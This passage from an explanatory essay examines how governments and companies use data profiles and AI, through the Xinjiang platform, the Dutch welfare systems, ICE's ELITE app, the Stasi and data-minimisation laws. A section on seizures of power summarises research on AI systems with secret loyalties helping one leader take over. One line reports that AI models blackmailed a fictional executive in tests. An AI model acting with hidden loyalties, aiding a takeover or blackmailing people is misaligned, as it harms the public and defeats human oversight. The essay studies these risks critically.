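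But only about 7% of the participants knew that they were part of a government scheme, while most had used a commercial one such as Sesame Credit, so many were approving of something closer to a loyalty programme. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) told some students that the state could use social credit for repression, and support fell among those students. Telling others that the system helps to keep social order did not raise support, presumably because state media had already told them so.

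Fear may also inflate the figures. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick found more than 90% support for the Communist Party when they asked people directly. Support dropped to between 50% and 70% in a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. That gap doesn't apply directly to social credit, which is a less dangerous subject than the Party, but it suggests that the true figure is below 80%.

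### The Xinjiang platform

In Xinjiang, a region in north-west China where many Uyghurs and other Muslims live, police use a different system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines records from checkpoints, cameras, phones, vehicles and home visits, and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officials use with the platform, reverse-engineered it with help from Cure53, a German security company, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

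The app does three jobs:

1. **Collecting.** Officials enter details about each person, from height and blood type to religious practice and relatives abroad.
2. **Reporting.** They record things they find suspicious, and the app lists 36 types of people who need special attention, including people who have returned from abroad.
3. **Investigating.** The platform sends an official to see someone, and the app gives him a form to fill in. He may have to check the person's phone for any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp and software that gets round internet censorship, and say whether the police should investigate further.

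Many of the triggers were lawful and ordinary. The platform could flag people for using more electricity than normal, using a phone registered to somebody else, or having a phone that had dropped off the network. Officials also looked for people who avoided the front door or rarely spoke to their neighbours. The rules that Human Rights Watch could read in the code were mostly simple conditions, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate". The platform may do more elaborate analysis on its servers, where outsiders can't see it. But it didn't need much AI, because its power came from combining records and from the number of officials who acted on them.

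A leaked police bulletin, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in *China Cables* (2019), covers one week in June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in southern Xinjiang, which had about 10 million residents. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant internment camps, and criminally detained another 706. About two-thirds of the people flagged were therefore detained within days.

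In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed another leaked list, of more than 2,000 detainees from the Aksu area. The platform had flagged one of them, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. The list gives the length of each call in seconds. When researchers rang the number, her sister answered.

The Chinese government says that it was fighting terrorism and extremism, that the camps were vocational training centres, and that all the trainees had "graduated" by the end of 2019. It called the leaked papers fabricated. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

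### The Dutch systems

In the Netherlands, independent courts and a free press eventually exposed what had gone wrong in two systems for finding welfare fraud. The first was System Risk Indication (SyRI). A 2014 law let agencies that suspected fraud in an area combine up to 17 kinds of records, including work, taxes, debts, housing, education and benefits. A government bureau replaced the names with codes and ran a risk model. It then restored the names of people the model flagged and passed them to the ministry, which could send a risk report to investigators. Agencies used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods of cities such as Rotterdam and Eindhoven.

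Civil rights groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But the government had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that fraudsters would learn to evade it, so the judges couldn't check how it worked or whether it singled out poor people and immigrants. The government did not appeal. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that none of SyRI's projects had found any new fraud.

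The other system, a risk model that the Dutch tax office used from 2013, did far more damage. It learned from past cases to decide which childcare benefit claims staff should check by hand. In *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International (2021) found that the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. Staff who reviewed a claim were not told why it had a high score, so they had little reason to doubt the model and no easy way to correct it.

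A high score only started a check, but the way the tax office applied the law meant that a check could ruin people. If a parent had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature or failing to pay part of the childcare bill, the office often demanded back the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It denied many parents a payment plan by claiming they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Tens of thousands of families were affected, some lost their homes, and the government resigned in January 2021.

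The model was only partly to blame for this. The tax office had begun treating parents this way before 2013, and some investigations targeted everyone who used a suspected childcare agency, with no individual scoring. The model mainly sent more people, disproportionately foreigners, into a process that was already merciless. If the rules had been milder, most of the people it flagged would only have had to spend an afternoon looking for receipts.

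### Pooling federal records in the United States

American agencies have traditionally kept their records separate, partly because of privacy laws from the 1970s. In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (2025), which aims to eliminate "information silos". It requires agencies to give designated officials access to all unclassified records in order to find waste and fraud. It also demands "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, even when a private company stores the data. The order applies only as far as the law allows. Its stated reason is sensible enough, because a benefits office without access to death records may keep paying people who have died. POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, argues that the order is not really about efficiency, weakens data security and helps the government to deport people.

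Agencies have used pooled records to check voters. SAVE, a system that for decades helped officials check whether immigrants qualified for benefits, gained access to Social Security records in May 2025. A state can now upload voters' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers in bulk. The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) explains that the system compares these with the Social Security records and either confirms that a voter is a citizen or requests more information. If the system still can't confirm citizenship, the state must ask the voter for proof.

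States had run at least 67 million voter registrations through SAVE by June 2026, when a federal judge ruled the expanded system unlawful (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). The judge found that agencies had "haphazardly combined" data they knew to be unreliable. The plaintiffs' lawyer said naturalised citizens face the greatest risk. The top lawyer at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) replied that the left was stopping the government from solving problems "they insist do not exist". In September the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the government keep using SAVE for now (CBS News, *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*).

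Courts have treated other transfers differently. In the same month, a federal appeals court upheld an order that stops the tax agency (IRS) from giving taxpayers' data to immigration authorities (Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). A lower court had found that the IRS broke the law more than 40,000 times. The IRS had handed over addresses even when the request contained random digits instead of a postal code, according to a Courthouse News article quoted in *DC Circuit Rules IRS Data Sharing Plan with ICE Unlawful* (lamplighter, 2026). But a New York judge refused to block the health department from sharing aid recipients' data, because the groups that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

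### ELITE

The clearest American example of flagging is ELITE, an app that the software company Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed the app in January 2026, drawing on internal documents and an ICE official's testimony. The app shows possible targets on a map and opens a file on each one. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, the file can show the person's name, photo, birth date and immigration number. The app also gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Some of the addresses come from the health department, and Fortune (2026) reported that the sources include Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

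DHS, which runs ICE, describes a much more modest role for ELITE. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* says that commercial language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, which officers would otherwise have to read themselves. Officers then review each lead. DHS concluded that ELITE is not a "high-impact" use of AI because its output is not a main basis for decisions about anyone. A high-impact system would have to meet stricter federal rules on managing risk.

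In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) says that ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with a final deportation order or serious criminal charges. The company denies that ELITE's purpose is to find places where many potential detainees live. Officers can also see in the data when they are not allowed to deport someone, for instance because a court has paused the case. Palantir says that it is not building a master database for the government, that data-sharing agreements govern what ICE can see, and that its software keeps a permanent log of everything users do.

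Sworn testimony in an Oregon court case conflicts with parts of these accounts. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that an officer compared ELITE to Google Maps, with markers for people who had an "immigration nexus". This term could cover anyone who had ever had contact with immigration authorities, including people who had since become citizens. Testimony also described the app's leads as generally "not accurate". Before one operation in Woodburn, an officer called an apartment complex "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an immigration nexus. The agents checked number plates, followed a van without confirming who was driving it, and arrested a woman inside. A face recognition app then suggested two different people as possible matches for her. One agent said his team had verbal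 orders to make eight arrests a day.

In February 2026 the judge barred ICE from arresting people in Oregon without a warrant unless the agent first has good reason to think that the particular person would escape before the agent could get one. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

Both sides may be partly right about the app. DHS's inventory concerns the AI, which may well do nothing except extract addresses. The officers were describing the whole app, whose map can influence where they go even if no AI ranks the people on it. But DHS's claim that officers carefully validate each lead is hard to reconcile with what happened in Woodburn. Palantir's claim that the tool is for specific people is also hard to reconcile with the user guide, which, according to EFF, explains how operators on special operations can switch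 off filters and display every target in a dataset. EFF adds that it never accused Palantir of building a single database. It objects that agents have little need for a single database if they can search many through one screen.

Palantir's audit log would help only if someone reads it and can punish misuse. In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, Loftus (2026) cites five ICE officials who said the app comes on every deportation officer's phone, and reports that new recruits could use it before passing their background checks. The government had not published a privacy assessment of the app. In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) point out that the public still doesn't know exactly where ELITE's data come from, how accurate they are or what part they play in arrests.

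ELITE may also be starting to cover people who aren't immigrants. Knutson (2026), in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show*, found a July report saying that Palantir still had to enter voter data from six states into the tool. Many of those records may already have been public. Court filings allege that ICE used ELITE to store photos and number plates of people who had watched its operations. ICE denies keeping a database of protesters, though officials have acknowledged collecting information on some of them (Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE denies having a protester database*). Palantir says it hosts the tool but does not control the data.

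### When almost every flag is wrong

Even a system far more accurate than any of these would flag mostly the wrong people if its targets were rare. In a country of 10 million with 1,000 real targets, such as people planning an attack, a system that finds 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else would flag 990 targets and about 100,000 other people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
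| Real targets | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,980 | 9,899,020 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 100,980 people the system flags, 990 are flagged correctly, a precision of just under 1%. The rest have done nothing. They far outnumber the correct flags because the system wrongly flags 1% of a very large group and correctly flags 99% of a tiny one.

The system is still impressive by the amplifier test, because it finds 990 targets, while picking the same number of people at random would find ten on average. A police force that treats a flag as a reason to look more closely has 99% fewer people to investigate. If a second check has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes, it will leave 980 targets and about 1,000 other people, so roughly half of the remaining flags will be right. But if the two checks use databases that copied the same wrong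 address, both will make the same mistake, so the second check won't catch it.

Checking also takes time. If 50 officers can each clear ten cases a day, they will need more than 200 working days to get through the list. An agency with a daily arrest quota has an obvious reason to skip the checks.

The dispute about ELITE is partly about these numbers. If officers search only for people with final deportation orders, as Palantir says, nearly everyone on the map is someone ICE may deport, and the main risk is a wrong address. If they search for anyone with an immigration nexus, the map includes many citizens and legal residents. A high confidence score would not help them, because it means only that the person probably lives at the listed address. SAVE has a similar problem. If it failed to confirm one citizen in a thousand, 67 million checks would produce about 67,000 letters to people entitled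 to vote, and some of those people would miss the letter.

Officials can use a tool to control people even if it is wrong 99% of the time, because they can penalise someone on a wrong flag, as in the example of Hanne's benefits. She might then have to prove her innocence without learning what she was suspected of. People who don't know what triggers a flag may stop doing lawful things that might trigger one, such as phoning relatives abroad or attending a protest. This gives officials some control even over people the system never flags, whether or not it helps a government stay in power.

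Better predictions would reduce mistakes only if the government is looking for people who have done something wrong. The Xinjiang platform correctly identified that Ms. T had received four calls from abroad, but receiving them was not wrongdoing.

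## Do richer profiles concentrate power?

A government that finds and punishes more people doesn't necessarily become harder to remove. It may have been secure without the profiles, or it may lose power despite them. East Germany is a good first case because its secret police kept detailed files on ordinary people for nearly 40 years without AI.

### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, left more than 111 kilometres of files and 1.7 million photos, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Tasks and Structure*. Filling the files took an enormous staff. The BStU, the agency that looked after the files until 2021, counts 91,015 full-time employees by 1988 and 189,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. That was one informer for every 89 citizens, according to the online archive Stasi-Mediathek. Including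 the full-time staff, about one in 60 East Germans worked for the Stasi.

Machines for opening and resealing letters saved the Stasi less labour than one might expect, because people still had to read the letters and decide which ones mattered. The Stasi brought in more of these machines in the 1970s, yet its mail inspection staff grew by 41.5% between 1979 and 1983.

The Stasi also used what it knew for *Zersetzung* (roughly "decomposition"), which meant secretly breaking up a person's life or a group. It often replaced arrest, at a time when political trials would have embarrassed East Germany abroad. The targets included peace and environmental groups, active Christians and people who had applied to emigrate. A 1976 directive, reprinted in BStU's *Die Methoden der Stasi*, told officers to ruin reputations by mixing true, checkable facts with plausible lies that nobody could disprove. It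 also recommended arranging failures at work, sending anonymous letters and compromising photos, and using the personal weaknesses of a group's members to set them against each other.

Much of this was manipulation, but blocking someone's promotion was also a punishment, and the victim might never learn that it was deliberate. These operations required intimate knowledge and a lot of time. Officers had to write a detailed plan for each operation and get it approved by the head of a department or district office. If the target was a group or somebody prominent, the plan went to the minister or his deputy.

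### What surveillance did to East Germans

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, measured how living among informers affected people after the regime had gone. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already poor or discontented, so the study compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. Each district's Stasi office chose its own strategy, while Berlin controlled almost everything else centrally, so these counties could be much alike except in how many informers they had.

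In the average county, 0.38% of the population were actively spying in the 1980s, or 190 people in a county of 50,000. Where a county of that size had 70 more spies, people trusted strangers less after reunification and took less part in politics. They also earned 84 euros less a month and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. The method assumes that the border counties did not differ in other ways that affect these outcomes. The effects grew stronger as the comparisons became stricter, which makes it less likely that some other difference explains them.

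None of this saved the regime. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, when the Stasi was near its largest size, and citizens' committees soon occupied its offices. The files may have kept the regime in power for longer, but there is no way to test that.

Digital surveillance may let modern governments deter people from taking part in politics with less damage to social trust. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, argues that both kinds of surveillance make people afraid to participate, but that cameras and software harm trust less because no friend or neighbour has betrayed anyone. A survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities supported this, although students' answers to a survey cannot show what 40 years of digital surveillance would do.

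### How much of the work can AI do?

The Stasi could follow only as many people as its staff had time for. AI could loosen that limit, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the Stasi archive holds 10,000 sheets per metre of shelf, or 1.1 billion in all. At two minutes a sheet, a person would need 37 million hours, or about 20,000 working years, to read it once. If each sheet comes to 500 tokens and a language model costs $1 per million tokens, the model could read everything for about $550,000. These figures are assumptions, but the saving would still be huge if the real cost were ten times higher.

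Surveillance involves gathering information and acting on it, as well as reading it. Phones, bank cards and chatbots now gather much of what used to require an informer, but acting on it has changed far less. Minxin Pei, whom Cheung (2024) interviewed about his book *The Sentinel State*, argues that political control in China depends more on the people who staff the surveillance system than on facial recognition and GPS tracking. Just Tech, a project of the American Social Science Research Council, describes some of their jobs. "Community public opinion monitors" promote state policies and check that residents follow the official ideology, while other officers oversee former prisoners and protesters or keep track of migrant workers.

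China's government has plenty of AI and still pays all these people. It may be using AI to make them more productive rather than to replace them, in which case a ruler could watch far more people but would still depend on a large workforce.

### Facial recognition and unrest

The best evidence that AI helps an autocratic government keep control comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 9,267 incidents of unrest in China from news reports between 2014 and 2020, and used 2,997,105 government procurement contracts to identify which local police forces had bought facial-recognition AI.

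Police bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest. This makes its effect hard to measure, because the places with the most facial recognition also tend to have the most unrest. A simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests.

Beraja and colleagues avoided the problem by using the weather, which affects whether unrest breaks out but the police cannot control. They used an algorithm to find which combinations of 18 weather measurements best predicted unrest in one place when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether such weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition than in places where they had less.

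An increase of one standard deviation in the amount of facial recognition that police had bought reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. When police had bought more cameras as well, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Nor did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. But the estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and given the study's standard errors, the reduction could be anything from about 2% to 54%. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats.

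The study measures purchases of facial recognition, not whole profiles. The police need at least a photo and a name to identify a face, and one contract specified a system covering at least 30 million people. But the results cannot show whether years of additional records about those people would have reduced unrest further. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not believe China's stability rests mainly on AI.

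There is some evidence that AI saves labour. Police forces hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. A government that needs fewer officers on the street depends on fewer people who might refuse its orders.

### Arrests instead of benefits

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) studies a system closer to a profile, the first phase of China's Golden Shield Project. The project gave local police a database of every resident's photo, ID number, address and household, and linked it to a watchlist and to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on the watchlist who has petitioned the government books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip.

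Xu theorises that dictators spend money on the public partly because they don't know who their serious opponents are. Suppose a county has 500,000 residents, 50 of whom might organise a protest. Giving every resident 100 yuan in benefits, enough to keep most people from joining in, would cost 50 million yuan. Watching and jailing the 50 organisers might cost only 10 million, but the police would have to know who they are. Better information should therefore lead to more arrests and less spending on the public.

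About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. After 2005, counties in the early group spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than the others, depending on the statistical model. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. The second phase added street cameras. For every ten counties that tried them first, there was only about one extra arrest of a political activist a year, but this almost doubled arrests from an average of about 1.3 per ten counties.

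Xu identified the early prefectures by a police ministry award for completing the project well, so their police may have been more capable or more favoured. Spending in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2005, which makes that explanation less likely. The gap in arrests had closed by 2017. Xu suggests the police may have arrested most activists by then, or that people had learned to hide.

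A government can also punish its opponents with much less data. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. It put their names into a simple program called Maisanta and sent the program to offices throughout the bureaucracy. Xu cites research showing that the earnings of people on the list fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. By the amplifier test, knowing that someone is an opponent may be far more useful to a ruler than knowing a thousand more facts about her.

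### When rulers misread their data

People who know someone is watching them tend to hide what they think. Suppose a city has 1,000 serious opponents of the government, and an AI model reading people's messages finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 800 other people. After a wave of arrests, half of the opponents it would have found stop writing about politics. The model now flags 400 opponents and 800 others, so its precision falls from 50% to 33% and the total number of flags falls from 1,600 to 1,200. Nobody has changed their mind, but a ruler who sees fewer flags could easily conclude that discontent is fading.

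Officials can make a government's information less accurate. Xu notes that the careers of Chinese county leaders depend on keeping their area stable, so they have a reason to report that all is well. A model trained on their reports will repeat their errors, but people may trust it more than the officials because it has no career to protect.

A ruler can be badly informed and still be safe. Opponents who hide their views from the government also hide them from each other, so each may believe that hardly anyone else would join a protest. But a sudden event could reveal how many people oppose the ruler, and the government may then get very little warning. Xu expects governments to keep much of their repression out of sight, partly so that people keep speaking freely enough to reveal themselves. Neither Xu nor Beraja and colleagues measured how accurately China's leaders understand public opinion,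 so it is unclear how much hidden opinions weaken them.

### Profiles in a seizure of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace them. Developers could also give AI systems secret loyalties, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that all of this required AI far more capable than any that existed then. Replacing soldiers and officials would also require armies and governments to hand over the work.

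If a ruler could replace everyone, he would have little need to know what his officials think. Profiles would be more useful before that point, while he still has to find opponents, check that his staff are loyal and pressure those who hesitate. The evidence for these uses varies widely.

| Step | What has happened | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Finding opponents | Police in China have used joined records to stop petitioners, and in Xinjiang to choose people for detention | Much richer profiles would find many more real opponents |
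| Checking loyalty | East Germany refused university places and promotions to people it suspected | AI can tell which officials would refuse an illegal order |
| Pressing individual officials | The Stasi used private knowledge against its critics, and AI models have blackmailed a fictional executive in tests | Someone could press enough officials at once to take or keep power |
| Replacing people who refuse | Chinese police forces hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition | AI can replace whole armies and civil services |

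Loyalty checks, like other searches for rare targets, can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose that ten of an army's 1,000 senior officers would join a plot against the ruler, and that a model correctly classifies 90% of the plotters and 90% of the loyal officers. It would flag nine plotters and 99 loyal officers. The ruler could dismiss all 108, but he would lose a tenth of his loyal officers and might turn some of the rest against him.

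Cheap AI also makes less difference to a dictator who wants to pressure a few hundred important officials, because secret police forces have always had enough staff to study that many people closely. AI would be more useful to plotters without a secret police force, such as a small group inside a company or a ministry. They could assemble files on key officials without having to trust dozens of investigators. They would still need a threat that works, and a general they threatened might arrest them rather than comply.

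*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, focuses on governments that already hold power. The researchers, most of them at Oxford, argue that AI lets officials move from recording offences to anticipating them. They point out that democracies do this too, with examples including the Dutch SyRI system and Quiet Skies, an American programme that secretly scored air travellers.

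These cases show that governments have adopted such tools, but not that the tools made leaders harder to remove. Barez and colleagues take no position on whether AI has been a central cause of the worldwide shift towards authoritarian politics. They also describe the systems as having no human in the loop, but several of the best-known ones rely on people to act on their output. Officials followed up the flags from SyRI and the Xinjiang platform, and ICE agents still decide whom to arrest after looking at ELITE. Such systems can concentrate power only as long as these officials and agents keep cooperating.

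### Do data give big companies an advantage that rivals cannot copy?

Companies normally can't arrest people, so their power depends on what they can sell, show or refuse them. Much of what companies know is easy to copy. A broker can sell the same record to a hundred customers, and small, freely downloadable models can turn a person's messages into a profile or be trained to persuade. A new company can therefore buy or build much of what took the large platforms years to develop.

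Having more users still helps a company learn how people behave in rare situations. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is in a particular kind of trouble, and that 5% of people in that situation would accept a certain offer. A company with 10 million users has 100 examples to learn from, so its estimate of that rate could be four percentage points off, while a company with a billion users has 10,000 examples and its estimate will usually be within half a point. For common situations, both companies have enough data, and the larger one gains almost nothing from its extra users.

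A platform also has a record of what its users did when it showed them different things, which it can extend by running more tests, and it has their attention. Brokers do not usually sell either. A rival may be able to buy the information that Hanne's father has died, but it can't pay to appear on her screen at half past two unless the company that controls the screen agrees. The ability to target ChatGPT's users has spread widely among advertisers, while OpenAI alone decides who may use it and on what terms.

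Work for governments can strengthen a company further. Beraja and colleagues found that in the two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, Chinese AI firms produced about 49% more software, including more for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Access to police data may be one reason, but the contracts also brought in money. Firms without contracts did not suffer, so the study does not show that the winners grew at their rivals' expense.

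Data also passes from companies to governments. Barez and colleagues report that Amazon's Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, had partnerships with more than 1,300 American police forces. The same data can give some recipients much more power than others. If a hundred companies bought Hanne's location history, most could do little worse than pester or overcharge her, but police who bought it could use it to decide where to arrest her.

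## How far does collecting less data reduce the risk?

If Hanne's weather app had never stored her location history, nobody could sell it to the police or to a house buyer. Data minimization is the rule that an organisation should collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose. This can weaken both influence and selection, since both usually start from records. How much it helps depends on who decides what data a purpose requires, and on how little data an actor needs to influence or select people.

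### Purposes and deadlines in European law

Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) contains the best-known rules for limiting the collection and use of personal data. Under its purpose limitation rule, an organisation must specify why it is collecting the data and may not later use them in a way incompatible with that purpose. The data must also be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The organisation may keep them in a form that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires.

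A weather app needs to know which town Hanne is in, but probably not which building. If the app collected her location for forecasts, it can't use that data to find mourners for a house buyer unless she agrees. Once she has her forecast, the app has little reason to keep her location. The GDPR sets no fixed deadline for deleting it, so each company chooses its own and must be able to justify it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *Principles of Data Protection* that storage periods should be a "strict minimum" and that companies should use personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose in another way.

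A company can weaken these rules by describing its purpose broadly. "A personalised experience" could justify collecting almost any data, whereas forecasting rain requires very little. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) argues that phrases like "improving user experience" are generally too vague to count as a purpose, and questions whether personalisation can be a lawful purpose. It also points out that the GDPR requires data to be adequate, so an organisation may have to collect more, for example to avoid inaccurate results for people from under-represented groups.

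Purpose limitation mainly weakens selection, which often depends on combining records that different bodies collected for different reasons, as the Dutch SyRI system did. Deletion deadlines weaken both routes when an actor needs a long history. A streaming service that erases its logs after a month can't tell that Hanne is up at three in the morning for the first time in six years. But a one-month deadline would not have stopped the house buyer, who approached her three nights after the funeral.

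### Maryland's necessity standard

Most American state privacy laws let a company collect data for any purpose it discloses, as Corporate Compliance Insights explains, so a company that wants more data can write a broader privacy notice. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act instead lets a business collect only what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a specific product or service that the consumer requested, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland*. The business may collect sensitive data, which include precise location, health and immigration status, only when strictly necessary.

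Maryland's law bans businesses from selling sensitive data, and Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* notes that the ban applies even if the customer consents. If Hanne lived in Maryland, the weather app could not lawfully sell the record showing her phone at the hospice. Her bank's record of the florist would have less protection, because the law exempts financial institutions that a federal privacy law already covers. The law also exempts government bodies, so it weakens selection by officials only indirectly, by leaving companies with less data to sell or hand over.

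A violation can cost a business up to $10,000, or $25,000 if repeated. But the law has applied to data processing only since April 2026, and until April 2027 the attorney general must consider giving a business 60 days to fix a violation (Burstein and Del Priore, 2025, *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland’s Comprehensive Privacy Law (MODPA)*), so it is too early to judge how well the law works. Businesses may also decide what is necessary by asking what a reasonable consumer would expect, and that standard could loosen as people get used to apps that remember a lot about them.

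### One request to every registered broker

Maryland's law limits what companies collect in future. California also covers data that brokers already hold. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) to submit a single deletion request that goes to every registered data broker, of which there are more than 650.

The *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, explains how the brokers find the right records without getting a list of names from the state. The platform turns each email address or phone number into a scrambled code. The same address always produces the same code, so a broker can scramble its own records the same way and look for matches. Users can add their phone's advertising ID or their car's identification number, which helps brokers find records without a name.

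Since 1 August, brokers have had to process requests at least every 45 days or face a penalty of $200 per request per day. Barnes & Thornburg's *California’s DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026) calculates that a broker that ignored requests from 5,000 people for 45 days could owe $45 million.

The first results look good, though few Californians have taken part. *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports more than 600,000 users by late November, about 1.5% of Californians, with an average of more than 200 deletions each. In October CalPrivacy said that at least 100 brokers had deleted data on 70% of users. *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?* (Safar) reports that only about 30% of registered brokers had begun processing requests by the agency's August board meeting. But that was a week into the first 45-day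 period, so the others were not necessarily breaking the law.

Brokers report the deletion figures themselves. In *The Fine Print*, Tobin (2026) points out that a broker can correctly report a record as deleted while keeping exempt data, backup copies and anything the person gave it directly. The figures also count a broker that held one phone number the same as one that held a full profile. Independent audits start in 2028. According to Freshfields' *DROP is Live* (2026), the proposed rules would forbid auditors to rely mainly on a broker's assurances. The rules would also make brokers check newly acquired data against old requests, including requests that matched nothing at first, since otherwise a broker could rebuild a profile.

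A broker that never registers does not receive the requests. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit counted fourteen brokers that California had penalised for failing to register by August 2026, including a marketing company that paid $52,400, but the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* identified hundreds of unregistered brokers in 2025. Some brokers had also made it harder to use the older method of asking each company separately. The Markup's *It’s easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026) reports that journalists found website code that obstructed deletion requests, and that much of it disappeared after they published their findings.

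DROP mostly makes it harder for strangers to pick out targets, such as fraudsters who buy lists of vulnerable people or agencies that buy location histories. Brokers may still keep information from public records, so a house buyer could learn of a death from a probate file. DROP does little to limit the influence of the companies Hanne uses, since her chatbot and her pharmacy may keep what she gave them.

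### What services lose

Companies often say that personalised services need long user histories. Biega and colleagues tested this claim on film ratings from about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films. They trained recommendation systems on all the ratings from 70% of these people, then gave the systems only a few ratings from each of the others.

| Ratings available per person | Share of data withheld | Typical error, in stars |
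|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.82 |
| 15, chosen at random | 79% | 0.83 |
| 1, chosen at random | 99% | 0.88 |

These errors are on a scale from half a star to five, and they are for the better of two systems; the other lost more accuracy. The averages also hide large losses for some individuals, and people's rating habits did not explain well who would lose most. A rule that kept the service from getting worse for any user would therefore allow much less deletion than one that protected the average.

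In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) looked for the smallest part of each person's film or music history that would preserve 98% of recommendation quality. A service could discard between a third and half of the data with one leading method, and between half and 84% with a simpler one. But when they allowed no loss of quality, the leading method needed about 98% or more of the data. A law that limits companies to "necessary" data could therefore let them keep half of someone's history or nearly all of it, depending on whether it lets them make their service 2% worse.

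The search also required the full history and often thousands of trial runs per person. It could help a company decide what to delete, but not what to avoid collecting.

The small losses in these experiments are partly bad news for privacy. If an ordinary recommender works almost as well without four-fifths of a profile, because it can fill the gaps from similar people's histories, then discarding that data will probably do little to hinder a system that makes the same kind of prediction but is designed to manipulate people. Collecting less data should help more when the harm depends on a particular record, such as one showing an evening spent at a hospice.

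### Why grouping records fails

Before sharing data, an organisation can try to hide the identities of the people in it. Removing names is not enough, because a few remaining facts single out most people. A stronger method, k-anonymity, makes the facts an outsider might know less precise until each record matches at least *k* − 1 others on those facts. With *k* = 10, the organisation might replace birth dates with five-year age bands and ZIP codes with larger districts, until at least ten people share each combination.

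A group can reveal a secret about its members if they all share it. Suppose Hanne is one of ten women aged 50 to 54 from her district in a pharmacy's published data, and all ten take blood-pressure tablets. Anyone who knows she is in the data can tell that she takes them without working out which row is hers. Two datasets that each look safe can also expose her when combined. If a hospital publishes a similar table, and only one illness appears in both of her groups, that illness is probably hers.

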